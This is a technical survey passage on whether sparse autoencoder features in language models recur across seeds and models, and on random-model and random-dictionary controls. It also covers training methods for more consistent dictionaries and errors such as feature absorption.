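A feature can recur because both models were trained on the same text. Bricken and colleagues found a latent in both transformers that fires on abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, with a correlation of 0.98. It reflects the many scientific papers in the models' shared training data. The feature is real in both models, but models trained on other text might lack it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that if a network's internal structure mainly reflects its data, studying networks may amount to studying the data. Testing models trained on different text would show which features depend on the corpus.

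A shared SAE recipe is a more serious problem, because it can make an artifact recur. For example, sparsity encourages wide SAEs to learn merged latents such as "blue square", which could recur across models and SAE seeds even if every model represents colour and shape separately. The ceiling calculation can't detect this, since the artifact raises both percentages. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty, width and sparsity rule and found the same ordering each time, but each test appears to have used the same kind of SAE for both models. Using a different kind for each model would be a stricter test.

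### Models that agree although their latents don't match

Features can also seem not to recur because of the method of analysis. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular-addition data had learned completely different circuits, an apparent counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that the networks' representations have equivalent geometry and topology.

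SAEs can hide agreement in the same way, for example by dividing a plane that both models use along different axes. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with pairs of latents that clearly shared an abstract theme but fired most strongly on different instances of it, which lowered their correlation. They therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

A latent in A1 with no match in B1 is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. The evidence is stronger if the latent also appears in A2 but not in B2, and stronger still if a probe trained on B's activations can't detect when the latent fires.

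## Control experiments with random models and random dictionaries

Tools can find similar latents because they share a training recipe that would produce similar latents from almost anything. To test for this, researchers run the same tool where there is nothing learned to find, and discount whatever it still finds. They can give the language model random weights or give the dictionary random directions. Interpretability researchers sometimes call this a "dead salmon" test, after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis showed apparent activity in a dead fish. Control tasks serve a similar purpose for probes.

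How much to discount a tool's score depends on what guessing would score. Suppose guessing scores 0.5, and a tool scores 0.9 on a trained model and 0.8 on a random one. The tool then beats guessing by 0.4 on the trained model, but only a quarter of that margin, 0.1, depends on anything the model learned.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer:

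| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, as above | Learned |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

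Heap and colleagues computed automated interpretation scores for 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions scored relatively worse on small models. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

The interpretation score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, much smaller SAEs with only four active latents per token were clearly worse at reconstructing activations but got similar interpretation scores.

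### How structure passes through a random network

A random network can preserve structure that was already in its input. Suppose an input $x$ is a sparse combination $z$ of directions $D$, plus noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, including which entries are zero. The simplest structure preserved this way is the identity of the current token. Even a random embedding gives the token "trainers" the same vector every time, nearly perpendicular to most others, so a latent can respond to that token and almost no other. The noise control removes this consistency, which explains why its latents were so hard to describe.

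Real layers do more than multiply matrices, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU. The outputs were easy to reconstruct from a few latents, even when the inputs were unstructured noise. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

A latent for "trainers" in a random model is accurate, because the model's activations distinguish that token. But finding the same latent in a trained model is little evidence about what the model learned in training.

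To separate simple latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is token $v$'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. This entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. It rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. One latent at layer 28 of a random model fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". A latent at layer 8 of the trained model fired on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

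In the random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy usually had lower interpretation scores. The trained model also had some latents with both high entropy and high scores. Averaging over all latents hides this difference, so comparing scores among latents of similar entropy would be a stricter test.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly argued that single-token latents raise the random model's score because "fires on this token" is the easiest description to test. One quoted an earlier control from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which an SAE on a random one-layer model learned many single-token latents. Its other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for them.

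Random models can also score clearly lower than trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw activation coordinates, without training a dictionary. On Qwen 3.5 4B, the average score was 0.801 for the trained model and 0.608 for a random one, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 175 features tested reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random model. In a random Mistral 7B, 11 did, which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. The paper tested only one seed for each random model.

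### Stability separates trained and random models

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether agreement between seeds can identify a random model when interpretation scores can't. They trained SAEs with the same settings on a trained GPT-2 and a randomly initialized one, then measured how often latents reappeared across SAE seeds. On the trained model, a large group of latents stayed stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random model, the stable share collapsed, leaving most latents unstable. Some of the random model's latents still had high interpretation scores.

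This is good evidence that the recipe alone doesn't produce the stable latents. The initialization procedure, data and sparsity rule were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the activations.

It is less obvious why the random model's single-token latents didn't recur across seeds. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs have only 16,384 latents. A random model's embeddings have no meaningful clusters, so there may be many equally good ways to group tokens into latents. With more latents than tokens, SAEs might learn the same single-token latents under every seed, and stability might no longer distinguish the random model from the trained one. Training wider SAEs on the random GPT-2 would test this explanation.

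### Dictionaries with random parts

The other kind of control keeps the trained language model and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The program draws each latent's decoder direction at random and never changes it. Training adjusts the encoder, so the SAE learns when to use each fixed direction.
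- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Training can change the decoder, but only slightly. After each step, the program moves any direction whose cosine with its random start has fallen below 0.8, an angle of about 37°, back to that limit.
- **Frozen encoder.** The program draws each latent's reading direction at random and never changes it. Training sets the threshold at which the latent fires and the direction it writes.

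They tested all the versions in four ways. They measured explained variance, interpretation scores, and how well one or five latents could predict a concept such as the sentiment of a review. They also tested causal editing. For example, they encoded the token "Paris", replaced the strengths of selected latents with their values for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French. They used a trained mask to select which latents to replace.

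These are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
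| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored slightly lower than trained SAEs on interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion is sound, but the summary makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is, because it takes the probing figure from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. The frozen decoder also used some information from the data, since its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, it explained 43.0% of the variance and scored 0.669 on one-latent probing.

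The frozen SAEs also look weaker when compared with the scores expected from guessing or doing nothing. Chance on the probing test is 0.5, so with five latents the trained SAE scored 0.349 above chance and the soft-frozen one 0.223, or 64% as much. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than no edit. On layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so that comparison is almost uninformative.

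Across two types of SAE and three model layers, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than restricted versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds on each side, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary when the same SAE is retested. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 on one-latent probing, or 0.016 on interpretation, for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the 0.03 gap between 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretation is probably real, while the same gap on probing could be noise. These thresholds are a rough guide, because the two studies used different SAEs and scoring models, and Korznikov and colleagues averaged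 their probing scores over three runs.

Chanin also found more serious problems with two other standard tests, which remove latents and measure the effect on probes. When the tests removed 500 latents, the scores fell as the SAE trained, so a barely trained SAE looked better than a finished one.

### What a dictionary near its start can still learn

The soft-frozen result doesn't mean that an SAE can do well without learning. A decoder direction at the limit has the form

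$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. If $u$ points along a true feature, $d$ has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within the limit of a given feature is practically zero. That rules out a close match to the feature, but it leaves room for a substantial partial one.

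Interpretation scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Neither decoder restriction limits what the encoder can learn, so a latent could fire on exactly the right passages while writing a mostly random direction. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these scores, and it did much worse than the others. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88.

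Like the transcoder latents that kept much of their random start, latents from two soft-frozen SAEs can learn the same $u$ and still fail to match, because their cosine similarity is only $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Two such SAEs could therefore have almost no matching latents and both score nearly as well as a fully trained SAE. A good benchmark score is not evidence that the activations determined the decoder directions, and researchers can't use it to decide which of two seeds found the model's own features.

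When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit further, raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 78.5% to 69.1%, but some other scores changed little. One-latent probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The choice of training activations can also affect these kinds of measures differently. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on a deliberately varied selection of activations often improved interpretation scores, while random sampling generally gave better reconstruction.

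Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their starting weights for part of training, as many transcoder latents do. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE reached 80% explained variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly changed. They call this lazy training. But their measurements cover only the first tenth of the run, and directions can keep changing long after reconstruction has nearly levelled off. Measuring the directions at the end of training would show how close they remain to their initial values.

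### Recovering known features

Data with known features are a more direct test than benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct number of total and active latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

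An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions. We can't infer from this what share of a language model's features an SAE recovers, because real features are unlikely to be random, independent directions. On a separate artificial dataset with related features, TopK again recovered them best. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other SAE types.

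Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage is specific to artificial data, because restricted TopK SAEs also came close to fully trained ones on Gemma. That inference is weak because the Gemma comparison used benchmarks that, by their own argument, can't measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

### Where trained dictionaries do better

Trained dictionaries clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compares an SAE with random directions on a model of how patients' diseases develop. The SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, against 67.2% for the random directions. It also scored 0.699 against 0.220 on a test of how well explicit rules could recover the latents. But the model's own activation coordinates, with a simple threshold, scored 0.751 on the same test, and random directions beat the SAE on some measures of association with particular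 contexts. The best control therefore depends on the claim, and for rule recovery the model's own coordinates were a stronger control than random directions.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) tests whether a latent's name is specific to that latent. It uses latents to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, then scores each latent on passages written for a different latent's name. If the name is specific, the latent should score low. Accuracy was 2% to 4% for SAE latents and 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions. Much of the difference may come from sparsity, because the random directions had no threshold and about half were active on every token. A random dictionary with as few active directions as the SAE would be a fairer control.

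A random dictionary can also show that a finding doesn't depend on a trained one. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) detects changes caused by fine-tuning in graphs built from SAE latents. When the experimenters replaced the SAE with the same number of random directions at the same sparsity, they could still detect the changes. The paper concludes that the signal is real but isn't evidence about the SAE's latents. The experimenters tested only one random dictionary, so others might not work as well.

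### What a causal intervention can establish

Changing a latent and observing a change in the model's answer rules out the possibility that the latent merely correlates with a concept. It doesn't show that the model uses the latent's direction as a unit. For a small intervention of size $s$ along direction $d$, the output changes by about

$$\Delta y \approx s\, g \cdot d ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Any direction that isn't perpendicular to $g$ has some effect.

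Suppose a later layer reads only the direction $(1, 0)$, and an SAE has a latent along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding 5 units of the latent's direction changes the activation by $(3, 4)$. The later layer responds as it would to adding 3 units of $(1, 0)$, so steering with the latent works even though the model never uses the latent's direction as a single feature. Looking for side effects can help only if the researcher measures something that the second coordinate affects.

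Editing several latents at once makes it even harder to support claims about any one of them. The model receives only the sum of their contributions, and many other groups could produce the same sum, including groups of partly random directions. The editing test also trains a mask to select the group, so some of its success comes from that search. Both points help explain how the soft-frozen SAE could match the fully trained one.

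A fair control would therefore run the same search on a random dictionary and compare edits of the same size. If the trained dictionary does no better, the intervention still shows that the edited activations influence the answer, but it gives no evidence for that dictionary's way of dividing them into latents. If one trained latent does much better than the best random alternative, and its counterparts from other seeds have the same effect, there is considerably stronger evidence that the latent matches something in the model.

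## Training methods that make runs agree, and what they cost

Researchers have tried to make separately trained SAEs agree by combining several runs, changing the objective or the weights, and changing the training text. Archetypal SAEs also had high agreement scores, but mostly because their runs started from the same dictionary, so a high score for any of these methods needs checking.

### Averaging several runs

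Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, trained eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and averaged their reconstructions. Averaging is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries into one and dividing every latent's strength by eight. The ensemble therefore has eight times as many latents as a single SAE, and about eight times as many are active on each token. They also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones.

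They repeated each method five times. To score agreement, they took each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other four runs and averaged the results. These are the figures for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with training times on one GPU:

| | Agreement | Explained variance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.581 | 92.0% | 11 hours |
| One SAE, eight times as wide | 0.268 | 94.8% | 60 hours |
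| Average of eight SAEs | 0.633 | 97.4% | 89 hours |
| Eight boosted SAEs | 0.583 | 99.5% | 125 hours |

The ensemble's latents are exactly those of its eight members, but each is now compared with the latents of 32 other dictionaries (four runs of eight SAEs) instead of four. The best match among 32 dictionaries is usually better than the best among four, so the gain from 0.581 to 0.633 doesn't mean that averaging made any latent more reproducible.

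Averaging did improve reconstruction, and Gadgil and colleagues show why. Let $m(x)$ be the average reconstruction of an activation $x$ over all possible seeds, and let $V$ be the expected squared distance between one run's reconstruction and that average. The expected error of an ensemble of $J$ runs is then

$$\lVert x - m(x) \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{J}.$$

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term, because the first is the error that all seeds share. Solving for both terms from the measured errors of one SAE and of eight suggests that this shared error is about 23% of a single SAE's error on Gemma 2 2B and 71% on Pythia-160M.

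An ensemble with many near-duplicates is also harder to edit. In one test, a classifier learns to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, and then the 20 latents most related to gender are removed. An ensemble may contain eight versions of the same gender latent, so removing 20 latents can leave many other gender-related latents in place. Boosting beat averaging in 10 of 12 comparisons across three language models and four pairs of professions, although its latents agreed less across runs.

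### Pooling the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid these duplicates with pooled SAEs, which start from the latents of several source SAEs with different seeds. They add a latent to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there is below 0.7. They then initialize the new SAE with the 16,384 pooled latents that recur most often among the source SAEs and train it on about 2 million tokens.

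The resulting dictionary is the size of an ordinary SAE and explains nearly as much variance. It scored slightly higher than a standard SAE on one-latent probing (0.673 against 0.656) and interpretation (0.850 against 0.818), and slightly lower on two tests that remove latents. Most of the compute goes into training the source SAEs, each on a billion tokens. Even with only four source SAEs, most of the new dictionary's latents were ones that recur often.

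The pooled SAE is warm-started from latents chosen because they recur, so some of its agreement with the source runs comes from that selection. With four source SAEs, a latent with a 50% chance of appearing in any other run will appear in all three of the others one time in eight. Choosing the latents with the highest estimated recurrence therefore also picks some that recurred by chance. The reconstruction and benchmark tests can't detect this. A better test would build two pools from separate sets of source SAEs, compare the finished dictionaries, and score each against runs that contributed to neither. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

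Two such pools would probably agree well, because a latent that recurs in 95% of runs would enter almost any pool. The agreement would also be meaningful, since the source SAEs started from unrelated weights. But the evidence about the language model comes from the recurrence in the source runs, and the pooled SAE only collects those latents into one convenient dictionary.

The brief retraining made some latents less reproducible. In one example, all the selected latents had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before retraining, and some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

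### Tying each encoder row to its decoder column

Other methods need only one run. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gives each latent an alignment score, $w_i \cdot d_i$, the dot product of its encoder row $w_i$ and its decoder column $d_i$. In public SAEs for three language models, the scores cluster near 1 and near 0.

If latent $i$ alone reconstructs an activation exactly, with no biases, then $x = z\,d_i$. Its strength is $z = w_i \cdot x = z\,(w_i \cdot d_i)$, so the alignment score $w_i \cdot d_i$ must be 1. In one SAE, latents with higher alignment scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in a larger dictionary (a correlation of 0.65).

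Aligned training fixes every score at 1. The program trains a free vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i .$$

If $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $v_i = (0.3, 0.5)$, the encoder row is $(1, 0.5)$. Training can change the second entry but not the first. If the encoder had to copy the decoder exactly, the row would be $(1, 0)$. Brzozowski and Chung found that this stricter rule worsened reconstruction.

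Aligned training improved reconstruction on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with almost no extra compute. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, it also cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero. On Gemma, TopK SAEs trained this way from different seeds ended up more similar to each other than ordinary TopK SAEs did. This difference appeared early and grew during training, which suggests that the method stabilizes training rather than just giving the runs a similar start.

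Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain to removing a freedom to rotate, but the constraint can't break a tie like the one on the circle, where each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column and the alignment score is 1 however far the three latents rotate. Part of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, since dead latents lower the average agreement. Comparing only live latents would show how much of the gain this explains.

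### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, make the numbering of latents matter. Their loss averages the reconstruction error over versions of the SAE that keep only the first $\ell$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to each cutoff. Latent 1 contributes to every term and the last latent to only one, so training puts the most useful latents first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with a few nested groups of latents.

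Researchers match latents before comparing them, so fixing the order helps only if it also breaks other ties. In a linear autoencoder with fewer latents than dimensions and no sparsity, the ordinary loss determines only a subspace, and any axes within it are equally good. If the decoder directions must be perpendicular, the only solution to the ordered loss, apart from sign, is the principal components in order of variance. Every run would then agree, but possibly on the wrong directions. If a model stores two equally common, independent features 60° apart, the principal components point along their sum and their difference rather than along either feature.

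Wang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. Both columns give mean cosines after one-to-one matching:

| SAE | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

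The ordered SAEs also had the lowest reconstruction error here, which surprised the researchers. In a second artificial test, ordered SAEs from different runs agreed about as well as the best alternatives did, but had higher reconstruction error.

On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed with each other more than Matryoshka SAEs with random groups did over roughly the first thousand latents, but less over the whole dictionary. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse and took more compute. On Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs with the same seed reached an agreement of 0.8 even though they trained on different text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents hardly move during training. If so, much of that agreement comes from the SAEs' shared initialization.

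### Changing the error measure, the firing rates or the text

The standard loss gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary. If the variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, leaving half of each unexplained adds 50 to the loss for the first and 0.5 for the second. Dividing each squared error by the variance along its axis gives the two equal weight. Gerasimov and colleagues found that moving towards such a loss reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. Some drop was likely because explained variance uses the unweighted error, which the new loss no longer minimizes.

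In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divide the latents into groups, give each group a target firing frequency, and adjust each latent's bias during training to keep its frequency near the target. They prove that a simpler version of the method recovers all the true features if the data follow their statistical model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that the grouped version matches TopK's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learns more consistent latents.

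Reserving latents for low frequencies might help because rare features are the least likely to recur across runs. But Chen and colleagues impose the same targets on every run, so if a target is wrong for some feature, all the runs could distort that feature in the same way.

The training text can also affect agreement. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *FaithfulSAE* (Cho et al., 2025) argues that text from outside sources can be partly unlike what the language model has learned to produce. Cho and colleagues report that SAEs trained on text generated by the model agree better across seeds. Generating the text takes extra compute. Generated text may also contain fewer rare topics, which would raise agreement by leaving out the features that are hardest to reproduce. Testing the finished SAEs on ordinary text would help to show whether agreement improves for this reason or because the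 generated text better matches what the model has learned.

### Errors that every run makes

The main objection to all these methods is that runs can agree and still be wrong, as the circle example showed. If the shared objective rewards a wrong dictionary, better training will lead all the runs to the same mistake.

Feature absorption is an example. Suppose a model has a feature $p$ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular feature $c$ for the word "short", both of length one. The activation on "short" is $p + c$. A dictionary with one latent for each feature uses both latents, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with latents along $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ uses only the latter, with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty. Its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", because its "short"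 latent already includes $p$.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only alongside another.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. In one, a latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A second latent, which responded to "short", supplied the information that the word starts with S. Removing the second latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but not after they had deleted that latent's "starts with S" component.

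Comparing decoder directions would miss this error. In the two-feature example, the "starts with S" latent points in exactly the right direction, and the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "short" feature, just above the usual threshold. Two runs with the same absorption would also match each other perfectly.

On Gemma 2 2B, Gadgil and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.60% for one SAE, 0.39% for an average of eight and 0.20% for boosting. Averaging may have helped because different seeds absorb different words, but it doesn't help when every SAE in the ensemble absorbs the same word. The counting method could also explain some of the drop, because the original measure by Chanin and colleagues counts absorption only when one latent has a much larger effect than any other, and near-duplicate latents in an ensemble split that effect.

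Changing the objective can remove the incentive for absorption. In the ordered loss, one term might include the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. The squared error on "short" is then 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active and 2 if it isn't, so this term penalizes absorption.

Wang and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that standard SAEs can share large errors. If two latents each have a cosine of $c$ with the true feature and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is $c^2$. The ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.814 with the true features, which predicts an agreement of $0.814^2 = 0.66$, and the measured agreement was 0.664. The standard SAEs averaged 0.479, which predicts $0.479^2 = 0.23$, but their measured agreement was 0.572. The calculation is only a rough guide because it uses averages, which chance matches raise somewhat. Still,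 the standard SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, which unrelated errors would not produce.

### Claims that need agreement and claims that don't

Song and colleagues found that agreement rose along with recovery of the true features in artificial data where the SAE had the right number of latents. They see agreement as a prerequisite for more ambitious goals, such as finding a complete list of a model's basic units. They are right about that goal, because if a model has only one correct list and two runs return different ones, at least one run is wrong. Agreement isn't sufficient, though, since two runs could return the same wrong list.

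Reusing labels from one dictionary in another also requires matching latents. Concluding that a model lacks a feature because an SAE has no latent for it requires them too, since another seed might have found one. Song and colleagues add the case of SAEs trained on private data. Outsiders can't inspect that data, so recurrence across runs gives them some reason to trust the published descriptions.

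Song and colleagues' earlier argument that steering and erasing knowledge also depend on stable latents is less convincing. If adding a latent's direction to a model's activations makes the model less sycophantic on new prompts, the intervention works, whether or not another seed would have found the same direction. Whether a latent predicts wrong answers can likewise be tested on new questions. The boosted ensembles, for example, usually removed gender information better than the averaged ones despite agreeing less across runs. Agreement does matter if the researcher claims that steering worked because the latent is one of the model's own units.
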